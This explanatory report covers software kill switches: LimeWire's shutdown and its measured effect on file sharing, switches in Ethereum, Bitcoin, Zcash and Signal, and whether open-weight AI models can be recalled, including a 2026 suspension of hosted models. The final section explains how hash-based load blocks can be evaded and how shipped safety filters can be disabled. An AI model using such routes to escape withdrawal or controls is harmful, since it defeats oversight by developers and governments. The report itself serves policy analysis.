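FrostWire nearly closed some years earlier when it lost its main way to reach new users, even though nobody had disabled any installed copies and the source code was still public. TorrentFreak reports that Google removed the Android app from its store after a company complained that FrostWire was hosting its copyrighted content. The team answered that the app was only a download tool and hosted nothing, but Google at first refused to restore it. More than 80% of FrostWire's users were on Android by then, and the team announced that it would stop work. It changed its mind when Google let the app back in.

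WireShare has fared worse. AlternativeTo's software directory entry, *WireShare*, lists the program as discontinued and dates its last version to October 2022. Existing copies may still connect, and anyone could resume work on the code. LimeWire's company has not updated its old official versions since 2010.

Gnutella still has at least one maintained client, gtk-gnutella, which is independent of LimeWire. Its home page, *The Most Efficient Gnutella Client*, lists a bug-fix release on 12 October 2026. Earlier versions had a built-in expiry date. The developers removed it in March 2026 and wrote in the release note that the program "will now run forever".

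## How much did file sharing fall after the shutdown?

Surveys by NPD Group, a market research firm, found that about 12% of US internet users downloaded music through file-sharing programs in the summer of 2010, and 9% did in the last three months of the year, when LimeWire shut down. That is roughly 5 million fewer people, and the shutdown probably explains most of the drop. Internet traffic data show a much steeper fall on Gnutella, while BitTorrent went on growing. The evidence on music sales is too weak to show an effect in either direction.

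### The NPD survey

*P2P Downloading on Decline* (Skates, 2011) reports that NPD surveyed US consumers aged 13 and over online in January 2011 and received 5,549 completed responses. NPD estimated how many people had downloaded music through a peer-to-peer (P2P) service, which lets users copy files from each other's computers.

Between the end of 2007 and the end of 2010, the share of internet users who downloaded music through peer-to-peer services fell from 16% (28 million people) to 9% (16 million), according to NPD. The average number of tracks per person also fell, from 35 to 18, according to MacTech's *With LimeWire shuttered, peer-to-peer music sharing declines* (2011). NPD's analyst, Russ Crupnick, said LimeWire's closure had a "powerful and immediate effect".

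Comparing 2010 with 2007 makes the shutdown look more effective than it was. SiliconANGLE's *NPD Group Believes Shuttering LimeWire has Caused Dip in American P2P Piracy* (2011) called it "a strange timeline", because it hides how much of the fall came before the shutdown. *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure*, a short news item on the Grammy Awards' website, puts the share at 12% in the third quarter of 2010, just before the shutdown. Four of the seven percentage points had therefore been lost by then.

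That leaves a fall of three percentage points, from 12% to 9%, in the quarter of the shutdown. Complete Music Update's *Did LimeWire's demise result in an instant fall in file-sharing?* (2011) called this a 3% fall, but it means the number of P2P music users fell by about 25%.

Complete Music Update also suggested that the drop might just be a continuation of the earlier decline. The share had fallen by four points over the previous eleven quarters, or a little under 0.4 points a quarter. At that pace it would have fallen to about 11.6% by the end of 2010 even if LimeWire had kept running. The shutdown is the obvious explanation for the other 2.6 points of the drop. This calculation is rough because the earlier decline may not have been steady. NPD also rounded its figures to whole numbers, so the actual drop could have been between two and four points.

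A bigger problem is that people were describing their own behaviour. Techdirt's *Drop In P2P File Sharing Due To Limewire Shutdown A Pyrrhic Victory* doubted that such surveys are reliable, especially just after a court has closed a service for being illegal. If a quarter of file sharers had kept sharing but stopped admitting it, the survey would have shown the same fall from 12% to 9%. Even so, Techdirt thought the drop was large enough to suggest that something had happened.

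Techdirt also complained that NPD worked for the entertainment industry. NPD did do analysis for the RIAA, as Geist noted in *NPD Group Fails Basic Math* (2012). That is a good reason to treat NPD's interpretation with care, but the firm also reported that FrostWire's share of P2P music users had doubled, a finding the RIAA probably did not welcome.

### Traffic on Gnutella and BitTorrent

Researchers measured Gnutella by counting the computers connected to it, a method that doesn't depend on people's honesty. They found 1.3 million in early 2005 and more than 3 million in January 2006. Even the later count was made nearly five years before the shutdown, so neither gives a useful "before" figure.

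Gnutella's share of the data that North American users uploaded at peak hours fell from 11.18%, in a report published shortly before the shutdown, to 2.12% in March 2011. Both figures come from Sandvine, a company that sells traffic management equipment to internet providers. TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Still Dominates Global Internet Traffic* (2010) gives the first figure, and Sandvine's *Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2011), published that spring, gives the second.

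Gnutella's share fell by 81%. The amount of data probably fell somewhat less, because total internet use was growing quickly. The average North American household's use rose from 15 to 23 gigabytes a month between the two reports. If total uploads grew at the same rate, Gnutella uploads fell by about 71%.

Most people who switched to FrostWire were still using Gnutella in March 2011, so their traffic is part of what remained on the network. The Gnutella figure leaves out people who moved to BitTorrent, even though they were still sharing files.

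BitTorrent's share of North American uploads rose from 34.31% to 52.01% over the same period, but this doesn't show that LimeWire's users moved there. BitTorrent grew even faster in Europe, from 29.97% of uploads to 59.68%, according to *BitTorrent P2P Filesharing Dominates EU Broadband ISP Internet Traffic* (MarkJ, 2011). Gnutella had almost vanished outside North America before the shutdown, so Europe had few LimeWire users to move. Something else must have caused the growth in Europe, and it may have done the same in North America. The two reports may also have covered different sets of internet providers, since Sandvine relied on customers that volunteered their data.

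All P2P file sharing made up 19.2% of North American peak traffic in the earlier report and 18.8% in March 2011. Sandvine concluded that P2P was "here to stay". Sandvine measured data, while NPD counted users, so this finding and NPD's loss of 5 million users can both be right. Eighteen songs might take up 100 megabytes, while a single film can take up 700 or more. Sandvine also found that 1% of subscribers accounted for almost half of all uploads. Millions of people who took a few songs each could have stopped without changing the total much.

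Traffic data also show the earlier decline less clearly than NPD's survey does. Arbor Networks, a network management firm, found that P2P fell from as much as 40% of internet traffic in 2007 to about 18% in 2009 as streaming video took its place, according to Advanced Television's *P2P major decline?* (2009). Yet Sandvine's figures for North America show P2P rising from 15.1% of peak traffic in 2009 to 19.2% in 2010. The results differ partly because Arbor measured worldwide traffic, and Sandvine also found that P2P's share halved in Europe.

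P2P's share of traffic can also fall just because other traffic grows. It dropped below 10% of North American traffic for the first time in 2013 (Sandvine, 2013), but by then video services such as Netflix had made total traffic much larger.

### Music sales

In *Did the RIAA's Prosecution of Music Piracy Impact Music Sales?*, Mitchell, Scott and Brown (2018) tested whether US album sales grew at a different monthly rate while LimeWire was available, which they dated from May 2000 to September 2010. They used monthly sales from 1994 to 2014, adjusted for season and population, and their model also allowed for Napster, incomes, long-term trends and news about piracy lawsuits.

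In the economists' fullest model, monthly growth in album sales was 1.75 percentage points lower while LimeWire was running, with a standard error of 5.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points lower to 8.5 points higher, so the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The economists concluded that piracy had no measurable effect on sales.

The method could hardly have detected an effect on album sales, though. Suppose LimeWire cut sales by 10% when it arrived, and they stayed at that lower level until it closed. Sales growth would be ten points lower in the first month and normal in the other 124. Averaged over the whole period, that lowers growth by less than 0.1 points a month, which is far too small to detect when the margin of error is about ten points. A jump in sales after the shutdown would be just as hard to detect.

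The study also left out single songs, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation because pirates tend to prefer them. It compared a whole decade with the years on either side, so it didn't really test the effect of the shutdown.

Techdirt's *Did Limewire Shutdown Increase Music Sales?* reported that music sales rose for five weeks in a row in February and March 2011. The shutdown seems an unlikely cause, because LimeWire had closed more than three months earlier and it is hard to see why its former users would have waited that long to start buying. A reader suggested a simpler cause, the albums that Adele, Justin Bieber and Lupe Fiasco had released in those weeks.

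A better test would compare places where many people used LimeWire with places where few did. Economists did this for Megaupload, a file-hosting site that the US government closed in 2012. They estimated that its closure raised three film studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5%. LimeWire's closure may have had a similar effect on music, but the comparison is rough because Megaupload stored the files itself and users lost them when it closed. LimeWire's users still had their songs on their own computers and could share them again through FrostWire.

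It is also unclear how much music the people who stopped sharing files would have bought. Geist reports that Columbia University researchers found that P2P users bought 31% more downloads than other people. NPD disputed this, replying that P2P users and other music buyers spent about the same. Neither finding shows how file sharing affects sales, because people who love music probably buy more and copy more.

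### How many people stopped and how many switched

NPD also asked which programs people used, and MacTech reported the results. NPD counted 16 million users in the last quarter, or 9% of internet users, so the 12% in the previous quarter were about 21 million people. The table multiplies each program's share by these totals to get its number of users. uTorrent is a BitTorrent client.

| Program | July–September 2010 | October–December 2010 |
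|---|---|---|
| LimeWire | 56% (11.8 million) | 32% (5.1 million) |
| FrostWire | 10% (2.1 million) | 21% (3.4 million) |
| uTorrent | 8% (1.7 million) | 12% (1.9 million) |
| All P2P music users | 21 million | 16 million |

LimeWire lost nearly 7 million users between the two quarters. FrostWire and uTorrent together gained about 1.5 million, and the total number of users fell by about 5 million. If everyone had used only one program, this would mean that roughly three-quarters of the people who left LimeWire gave up P2P music downloading and a quarter switched.

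Someone who already used both LimeWire and uTorrent could drop LimeWire without adding to uTorrent's numbers, so more people may have kept sharing files than the table suggests. The figures for individual programs are also based on small groups. If NPD's earlier survey was about the same size, uTorrent rose from about 53 respondents to 60, which could easily be chance, while FrostWire rose from about 67 to 105, which is less likely to be chance.

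The last quarter also includes most of October, when LimeWire was still working. NPD counted anyone who used it in those weeks as a P2P user, even if they stopped for good on 26 October, so the number still downloading in December was probably below 16 million. If all 5.1 million remaining LimeWire users had stopped and used nothing else, it would have been about 11 million. That is an extreme case, because some still had version 5.5.10 and others would have found a replacement.

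LimeWire and FrostWire had about 13.9 million users between them before the shutdown. If only FrostWire's 3.4 million were left by March 2011, the two programs had lost 76% of their users, which is close to the fall in Gnutella traffic. It is therefore unlikely that millions of people had moved to FrostWire and hidden it from NPD, though they could have hidden a move to BitTorrent.

Early reports made it seem that far more people had switched. TorrentFreak contacted the makers of the main alternatives just after the shutdown, and all of them reported a large rise in downloads, according to Music Week's *P2Ps see traffic rise after LimeWire closure*. They gave no exact figures and had an incentive to appear popular. Downloads may also overstate how many people switched, since one person could have tried several programs and kept none.

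Golden's account on Freedom to Tinker is closer to NPD's numbers. He wrote that many people stopped using Gnutella, though a substantial number switched to FrostWire. Techdirt thought LimeWire appealed to less technical people, who used it more like a radio than as a way to build a collection. It expected them to move to YouTube, Pandora and similar services. One of its readers added that many people who could use LimeWire never learned to use BitTorrent. People who moved to streaming would have left NPD's count of P2P users without buying any music.

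NPD's figures can't show whether people who stopped in late 2010 came back. ISPreview's *NPD Group Report 17 Percent Fall in P2P Internet Music Piracy* (2013) reported that NPD estimated 21 million people downloaded music through P2P services in 2012, down 17% from 2011. That implies about 25 million in 2011, well above the 16 million at the end of 2010. But the later figures come from an annual study, which probably counted anyone who had downloaded music at any point in the year, while the earlier ones are quarterly. The annual study also put the peak at 33 million in 2005, while the quarterly figures put it at 28 million in 2007.

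The shutdown itself probably reduced the number of Americans downloading music through P2P by a fifth to a quarter, at least for a few months. That is a little over a third of the total decline since 2007. FrostWire was free, worked almost exactly like LimeWire and took minutes to install, yet most people who left LimeWire don't seem to have switched to it. Many users stopped sharing files even though Lime Wire's kill switch could not stop anyone determined to continue.

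## When have kill switches held in other open-source software?

Kill switches have lasted in open-source software mainly where people who removed them lost access to something they needed, such as a shared network, a server or regular updates. The code for the switch has usually been easy to remove. Ethereum, Bitcoin, Zcash and Signal all built some kind of switch into source code that anyone could edit.

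The first three are cryptocurrencies. Each keeps its record of payments in a blockchain, a shared list that thousands of computers store and check. These computers, called nodes, run a client and add new payments in batches called blocks. Nodes have to follow the same rules, or they reject each other's blocks and the chain splits in two. Signal is a messaging app whose messages all pass through its own servers.

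| Kill switch | Trigger | Who controlled it | Who removed it | What removal cost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's difficulty bomb | Block number | Developers proposed the timing, and node operators had to adopt it | Ethereum Classic in 2018, ETHPoW in 2022 | Little for Ethereum Classic; ETHPoW lost most of Ethereum's users |
| Bitcoin's alert system | Signed message | A few people with a secret key | Bitcoin's own maintainers, by 2018 | An emergency warning channel |
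| Zcash's end-of-support halt | Block number | The developers, until they released each version | Early users could turn it off | Support, and later the network's upgrades |
| Signal's expiring builds | Age of the app, or a refusal by the server | Signal | Punkt, a phone maker, removed at least the expiry notice in 2024 | Nothing at once, but its app still needed Signal's servers |

### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

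Ethereum began with proof of work, in which miners use computers to compete to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next block and earns new coins. Ethereum's developers planned to replace this with proof of stake, which gives the job of adding blocks to people who have put up coins as a deposit. The change, called the merge, would end the miners' income, so they had a reason to keep the old chain going.

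The developers therefore wrote a timer into the network's rules. As the chain grew, the puzzle would become harder until miners could no longer produce blocks. Developers called this frozen state an "Ice Age" (Fortune, 2022).

Ethereum Classic's *ECIP 1041*, a proposal to remove the bomb from a rival version of Ethereum, gives the formula. Difficulty is roughly the number of guesses that miners need to find a block, and the network normally adjusts it to keep blocks coming steadily. If a block is slow, the next block's difficulty falls by 1/2048 for every ten seconds after the first ten. It can't fall by more than 99/2048, or just under 5%, at a time. The bomb adds an extra amount to every block:

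extra difficulty = 2ⁿ, where n rises by 1 every 100,000 blocks.

At block 5,900,000 the extra amount would have been 137 billion, or 2³⁷. By block 6,500,000, after six more doublings, it would have been about 8.8 trillion. At first the normal adjustment can offset the addition, so blocks slow only a little. Once the addition exceeds about 5% of the total difficulty, the adjustment can no longer offset it, and difficulty rises no matter how slowly blocks arrive. It rises again after each doubling.

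The bomb would go off automatically, and nobody could cancel it remotely. To postpone it, the developers had to publish new software and persuade node operators to install it before a particular block. They did this several times because the merge was not ready. The last delay, an update called Gray Glacier, took effect on 30 June 2022 and postponed the bomb by about 100 days, according to Fortune (2022). The merge followed that September.

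People who disliked a planned change to Ethereum could normally refuse to upgrade, but the bomb would make their old software grind to a halt. One proposal published by Ethereum called for the developers to remove the bomb because it left users with "no choice and therefore no power". In *EIP-1240*, Zoltu (2018) also proposed removing it, because he thought it rested on a mistaken belief that miners decide which code everyone runs. If he was right, the bomb was unnecessary, since miners who didn't upgrade would have been earning coins that nobody accepted. Neither argument persuaded Ethereum's developers, and Zoltu's proposal is now marked as withdrawn.

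Ethereum Classic removed the difficulty bomb, which it had inherited with the rest of Ethereum's code. The two networks split in 2016 in a dispute that followed the collapse of The DAO, an investment project that ran on Ethereum. Artamonov (2016), in *ECIP 1010*, proposed freezing the bomb at its current level for about a year, from block 3,000,000 to block 5,000,000. CoinDesk's *What to Expect When Ethereum Classic Defuses Its 'Difficulty Bomb'* explains that the community wanted time to decide whether to move to proof of stake too.

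Ethereum Classic decided to stay with proof of work. Its *Defuse Difficulty Bomb Hard Fork Upgrade* (2018) scheduled the bomb's removal for block 5,900,000, expected in May 2018, to avoid "collapse of the network". The change set the extra difficulty to zero. The proposal called this "a trivial modification" for most clients, and some needed only a configuration change.

Getting everyone to make the change at the same block was harder. If only one miner had deleted the bomb, every other node would have rejected that miner's blocks. Ethereum Classic's users could delete it together because they mostly agreed, and they gave up very little by doing so because they had left Ethereum two years earlier.

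A group of Ethereum miners did the same in 2022, shortly before the merge. They called their planned chain ETHPoW and announced in a letter that they had "dismantled the difficulty bomb", as Fortune (2022) reported. They launched the chain that September, but most of Ethereum's users and businesses stayed with the main chain. The miners could keep mining, but the coins they earned were worth much less. This supports Zoltu's argument, because losing Ethereum's users hurt the miners' plan far more than the bomb did.

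### Bitcoin's alert system

Bitcoin's maintainers could once send a message to every node on the network. Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system* describes a design much like LimeWire's signed settings file. Every alert had to be signed with one private key, and it included a text, a priority and a list of the Bitcoin versions it applied to. Nodes passed alerts on whenever they opened a new connection, even if their own version was not on the list.

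Up to version 0.3.20, an alert could also put the client into a "safe mode" that blocked some payment commands, so early Bitcoin had a partial kill switch. In later versions, an alert mostly just displayed a warning. But when Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell was planning to send one last alert, he told other developers that he expected a few companies had set their own systems to shut down automatically on receiving one (Maxwell, 2016, *Completing the retirement of the alert system*).

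The known holders of the key were Satoshi Nakamoto (Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator), Gavin Andresen (his successor as lead developer), and a forum administrator known as theymos. There may have been others. CoinDesk reported that the full list was secret and that this was partly why the key was eventually made public.

The maintainers used the system to shut itself down. Bitcoin.org's notice *Alert System Retirement* (2016) lists the steps:

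- On 19 January 2017 they broadcast a final alert that overrode every other alert and blocked new ones. It displayed the words "Alert Key Compromised".
- In March 2017 they built the same alert into version 0.14 of the main client, so that newer nodes would keep passing it to older ones.
- On 3 July 2018 they published the private key.

Publishing the master key carried little risk because by then it could do little. Maxwell wanted it public so that nobody would mistake it for a "special trusted source of authority". Publishing it would also remove the advantage of anyone who had kept a secret copy.

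The maintainers had meant to publish the alert key sooner, but they postponed the release in May 2017 after finding flaws in the old alert code that an attacker with the key could exploit. Other cryptocurrencies had copied Bitcoin's code, including the alert system, so the maintainers had to warn their developers too. By July 2018, they estimated that fewer than 4% of Bitcoin nodes were still vulnerable. A kill switch can be a security risk in every program that inherits it, even if the program's developers never intended to use it.

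In return, the maintainers gave up a quick way to warn users in an emergency. They thought this was a small loss because people could read about serious problems in the news. Users gave up even less, because alerts were never part of the rules that nodes had to agree on, and a node that ignored them still accepted the same payments and blocks as everyone else. Eric Voskuil replied to Maxwell that libbitcoin, a separate Bitcoin program, included the alert key only for reference and had never used it in its node.

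### Zcash's end-of-support halt

The original client for the cryptocurrency Zcash, zcashd, was a fork of Bitcoin's. Zcash's *Release Support* explains that the developers put a block number into every release, usually one the chain should reach about 16 weeks later. When the chain reaches that block, the program closes and won't restart.

The node counts the blocks itself, so the halt doesn't depend on anyone sending a message. The developers choose the number before release and can't change it in copies people already have. Zcash Z3's *Zcashd version lifecycle* compares the result to a metronome that keeps everyone's updates in time.

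Zcash's developers give three reasons for the halt. They can't maintain old versions indefinitely, they can plan incompatible changes more easily if they know when old versions will stop, and they treat each upgrade as a new decision by the user to accept the network's rules. The third reason overstates the user's freedom a little, because someone whose program has just stopped is under some pressure to agree. But users can get a different version from someone else, and the developers suggest this to anyone who wants other rules.

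The first version with the halt, 1.0.9, had a setting to turn it off. Electric Coin Company's *Release Cycle Update* promised that users would always be able to opt out, though the company would help them only with upgrading. The later policy on the support page doesn't mention such a setting and directs users elsewhere for a program with a different halt. The company seems to have dropped the setting and left forking as the way to avoid the halt.

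The last halt came on 18 July 2026, at block 3,417,100. Zcash had replaced zcashd with newer clients, and its code page records that "every unmodified" node running the final version shut down. The page gives no count of modified nodes. Anyone with the source code could have deleted the check and kept running zcashd, but only until the network next changed its rules. That change was due about ten days after the halt, at block 3,428,143, according to Cobo (2026), a company that stores cryptocurrency for customers. Tatum's *Zcash (zcashd) End of Life & Migration to Zebrad* confirms that zcashd would not support it.

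The zcashd halt is the clearest case of a kill switch that was easy to remove but hard to manage without. A node with only the halt removed could not have followed the upgraded chain. Its owner could have added the new rules to zcashd, but that is much more work than deleting a check, and they would have had to repeat it for every later upgrade.

Zcash had timed upgrades this way before. According to the release notes for version 3.0.0, it scheduled its Heartwood upgrade to begin after an older release that could not support it had halted. Old official nodes would then stop before they could end up on the wrong chain.

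Updates can matter even more in an emergency. In June 2026, Zcash released a version that temporarily refused blocks containing payments from Orchard, one of its systems for private transactions. A miner who missed the update and included such a payment risked losing the block reward because other nodes could reject the block.

People who followed the rules also faced extra work. Tatum, which runs nodes for other companies, moved its customers to a newer client called Zebra. Zebra lacked a built-in wallet and one of the interfaces that zcashd offered, so some customers had to rewrite their software before the July deadline.

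Zebra has a halt of its own. In Zcash Foundation's *end_of_support.rs*, the file that contains it, the calculation for version 7.2.0 comes to

3,629,432 + 16 days × 3,456 blocks a day = block 3,684,728,

which the network should reach around 17 December 2026. The program checks once an hour and closes after that block. A programmer who wanted another year could replace the 16 with 381 and rebuild it. Outsiders can also keep a fork up to date with the network's rules, as the makers of Zakura, a faster client based on Zebra, have done. They keep access to the network only as long as they keep up that work.

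Horizen, another cryptocurrency built from Zcash's code, kept the halt, though its developers could have removed it. Horizen's *Deprecation Policy* describes the same 16-week limit and says it protects people from unknowingly running an outdated, insecure version. Horizen also kept a setting to disable the halt, in case no new version was ready in time. Forks don't always remove kill switches, because some of their developers want one for the same reasons as the original developers.

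### Signal's expiring builds

Signal publishes its source code too, but official versions of the app stop working after 90 days, according to Signal's *Why am I seeing this banner on my linked device?* *Ensure adhoc builds expire correctly*, a change to the desktop app's code, shows that the app calculates its expiry date from the day Signal built it. The limit is only 30 days for people who turn off automatic updates and for certain special builds that can't update themselves. The app also checks for an expiry date set remotely, so Signal can retire a version early.

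Expiry lets Signal change how the service works without supporting old apps for years. When it introduced a way to hide phone numbers in February 2024, Signal said all official apps would respect the setting in about 90 days, because older versions would have expired by then. An unofficial client, signal-cli, has to keep up with the same schedule. According to its instructions, releases older than three months may stop working correctly, because Signal can make incompatible server changes once old official apps expire.

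Punkt, a Swiss company that makes simple phones, inherited the expiry date when it built its Pigeon messaging app from Signal's code. In September 2024, Pigeon users began to see a message that their version of Signal had expired. In *Pigeon release note 2.0.0020* (2024), Punkt told them to uninstall the app and install a new one based on more recent Signal code. The message returned less than three months later, and this time Punkt removed the pop-up, according to its *Pigeon release note 2.0.0022* (2024). It is not clear whether Punkt also removed the expiry check behind the message.

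Even a fork with no expiry date needs Signal's servers to reach Signal's users, and the fork's makers can't change those servers. Signal says it will deactivate an account if the owner's main phone stays out of date too long. In February 2025, according to its code history, Signal also added a server filter that blocks an old interface for particular versions of the app. Users can't remove a server's block by editing their own copy, as they could an expiry date, but a fork could probably evade it by reporting a newer version number than its own and following the current protocol.

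Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, ended one fork, LibreSignal, without any of these measures. LibreSignal offered a version of the app for people who avoided Google's software. Its developer wrote on the project page that Marlinspike had earlier demanded the removal of Signal's predecessor from F-Droid, a store for open-source apps. F-Droid complied, though the licence did not require it to. LibreSignal later shut down. A user quoted by Mzee in the forum thread *LibreSignal* linked to the project's notice, which blamed a comment Marlinspike had made in the project's discussion pages. He preferred forks not to use Signal's name or servers, according to *is it really FOSS?*, a site that reviews software licences.

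Molly, an Android fork of Signal with stronger protection for stored messages, is still active. PrivacyTools reports that it follows Signal's updates about two weeks behind and relies on Signal's servers to carry messages. Its developers could run their own server, since Signal publishes that code too, but their users would lose contact with everyone on Signal. So far Signal has tolerated Molly. It is unclear how well Signal's servers could block a fork whose developers were determined to stay connected, because Signal does not seem to have tried very hard.

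### Why some switches cost more to remove

Developers could remove any of these switches by editing the source code. Ethereum Classic's developers replaced a formula with zero, and Zebra's limit is a number in a text file. The consequences of removing a switch depended on what users still needed from others. Signal's users needed one organisation's servers, and Zcash's needed a network whose rules kept changing. Bitcoin's users could remove the alerts without losing anything they relied on.

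Ethereum Classic fits less neatly. Its users depended on a shared network, as Zcash's did, yet they removed the difficulty bomb easily because they all moved at once. Leaving a shared network is much harder for one person than for a whole community. A server is different, because Signal users who left together would still have to pay for and run a replacement.

LimeWire's case was closer to Bitcoin's, since users of versions without the remote-disabling code kept full access to Gnutella. The network did decline afterwards.

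These comparisons are weak evidence about a permanent shutdown, because most users had a free official replacement and little reason to resist. Zcash and Signal use their switches to move people to a newer version of the same program, and Ethereum's developers wanted to move people to a new version of the network. If Zcash's developers had stopped every node and offered no replacement, many more people might have deleted the check, and together they could have kept the old rules going. Lime Wire's shutdown is a harder test because it left users with no official version.

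The maker of a downloaded AI model that runs offline has even fewer ways to enforce a kill switch, because the model needs neither a server nor other people's cooperation.

### How much use remains after a shutdown

A simple formula separates the strength of the switch from what people do next. Let s be the share of copies that contain the disabling code, and r the share of those copies that receive the signal. Let m be the share of disabled users who move to a copy without the code. Then

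remaining use = 1 − s × r × (1 − m).

Suppose 100 people use a program, with s = 0.8 and r = 0.95. These numbers are only illustrative. Eighty people have the code, and 76 of them receive the signal and lose the program. If m = 0.3, about 23 of the 76 find another copy and 53 stop, so remaining use is 47%. If m = 0.9, fewer than 8 people stop, and remaining use is 92%.

The same switch therefore removes about half of all use or almost none of it, depending on how many people look for a replacement. Improving the switch makes little difference when m is high. With a perfect switch (s = r = 1), remaining use equals m, so perfecting the switch would lower remaining use only from 92% to 90% if m = 0.9, but from 47% to 30% if m = 0.3.

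The designs in this section affect different parts of the formula. Signal's short expiry keeps s high because people can't keep using a version that predates a new control. Zcash's halt puts r close to 1 because each node counts blocks itself and doesn't need to receive a message. Dependence on a server or a changing network lowers m by making a modified copy less useful.

NPD's survey gives rough values for LimeWire. If "use" means all music downloading through P2P programs in the US, about 32% of users lost LimeWire in late 2010, and perhaps a quarter of those switched. The formula gives 1 − 0.32 × 0.75, so 76% of use remains, which matches the overall fall NPD found. The match doesn't test the formula, because the estimate of m came from the same survey.

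The formula counts someone who moves to a worse program as full use, and it leaves out new users and people who come back months later. A patched Zcash node would have counted as remaining use on 19 July 2026 but been nearly worthless by August.

It also describes users as a group, and their number can fall a great deal while the people someone most wants to stop carry on. A record company that wants fewer illegal downloads might be delighted with 47%. That figure would be of little use to a government trying to keep a program away from one criminal group, because the group needs only one working copy and has a strong reason to look for it. For a determined user, m is close to 1 whatever the average is. Making replacements slightly harder to find can put off millions of casual users without stopping that group. To stop it, someone would have to make sure no usable copy remained, or control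 something every copy needs, as Signal does with its servers. Even then, the group could switch to a different messaging app.

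## Can a developer withdraw an open-weight model after release?

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic turned off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer within hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. No developer could do this with an open-weight model. It could stop offering the model and ask websites and cloud companies to do the same, which would probably cut off many users, but copies that people had already downloaded would keep working.

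### The June 2026 shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, although the letter did not ask for a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

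The government was worried about a jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards) that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days of worldwide shutdown, from 12 to 30 June. That is about right for Fable, the version for general use. But the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again a few days before the controls ended, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June, Anthropic only announced that the controls were over. It promised to begin restoring access the next day, according to its notice, which the programmer Willison (2026) reposted.

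As Rozenshtein points out, Anthropic could comply because it hosted both models and their weights never left its servers. To turn them off, the company only had to refuse customers' requests. Hosting the models also made the shutdown easy to reverse.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objected that "an export control only works on something that lives in one place". In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he pointed out that two Chinese companies had released capable open-weight models at around the same time: Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. He conceded that this didn't prove they matched Mythos, but he argued that the order had done little for safety. GLM-5.2 is also a useful test case for withdrawal. If a government had sent Z.ai a similar letter a month after the release, Z.ai could have closed its own service that evening, as Anthropic did, but it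 could not have recalled the copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

### What a downloader actually has

An open-weight release is a folder of files. It usually contains:

- the weights, often split across several large files;
- a short configuration file that describes the architecture, such as how many layers the model has and how wide they are;
- a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number;
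- a licence and some documentation.

The weights take up nearly all the space. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and at two bytes each that makes

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes.

Storing each weight in one byte halves the model's size from 810 to 405 gigabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two figures for the graphics memory needed to load the model. Storing weights less precisely, which is called quantising, reduces quality to some extent but lets people run a model on cheaper hardware. A model with 8 billion weights needs only 8 gigabytes at one byte each, which many personal computers can hold.

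An open-weight model's files do nothing until the user opens them with inference software, which reads the configuration, loads the weights into memory and does the calculations that turn a question into an answer. This software often comes from people with no connection to the model's developer.

Many early models were released in a Python format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as numbers and can run those instructions when the file is loaded. A developer could in principle have hidden a check for a shutdown signal there. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, developed a replacement called safetensors, which holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Most large releases now use it, and anyone with an old pickle file can remove the instructions by converting it.

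The table compares a downloaded model with LimeWire and with a hosted model like Fable.

| | LimeWire 5.5.11 or later | Downloaded open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that obeys a signal | In the installed program | None in the weights | On the provider's servers |
| Channel for the signal | simpp.xml | None | The provider's own systems |
| Who can send it | Lime Wire LLC, which held the key | Nobody | The provider |
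| Needs a connection to be useful | Yes | No | Yes |

The inference software is most like a LimeWire client, since it is a program and could contain a kill switch. Its makers could release a new version that recognises the GLM-5.2 files by their hash and refuses to load them. A user could get around this by keeping the old version, using a different program, or changing a single weight, which would change the file's hash but leave the model's behaviour almost the same.

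Z.ai would not control that switch anyway. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee and Li (2026) studied llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on people's own devices. They found that control over local inference was shifting to hardware vendors, model distributors and the project's core maintainers, and that Hugging Face had absorbed the project in February 2026. Those groups have influence over new models, because llama.cpp cannot run a new architecture until someone adds support for it. If the maintainers declined to add it, the model would spread more slowly. They have much less power over a model that the software already supports, and programmers who disagreed with them could fork llama.cpp, as others forked LimeWire.

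A developer could also ship the weights with a separate program that checks for a shutdown signal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that anyone who has the model can trivially disable filters shipped with it to block harmful requests. A shutdown program would have the same weakness.

### Ending the licence

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 comes closest to a legal recall. Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then "delete and cease use of" the model. The terms ban some uses, including military work. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property also loses the licence. But Meta has no general right to take the model back from people who have kept to the terms.

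Even when a user has broken the terms, the licence relies on that user to delete the model. Meta would have to learn about the breach, work out who was responsible and possibly sue in another country. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Llama for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited, as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. The people a government would most want to stop would probably ignore a termination notice, though a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect would probably obey one.

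Copyright may not even cover weights, since an automated process sets them rather than a human author. If it does not, a licence may be only a contract between the developer and whoever accepted it, and someone who got the files from a friend might never have accepted it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to the web hosting company Vercel (2026). That licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, and has no clause that would let Z.ai end the permission. Z.ai could put stricter terms on its next model, but people could go on using GLM-5.2 under the old ones.

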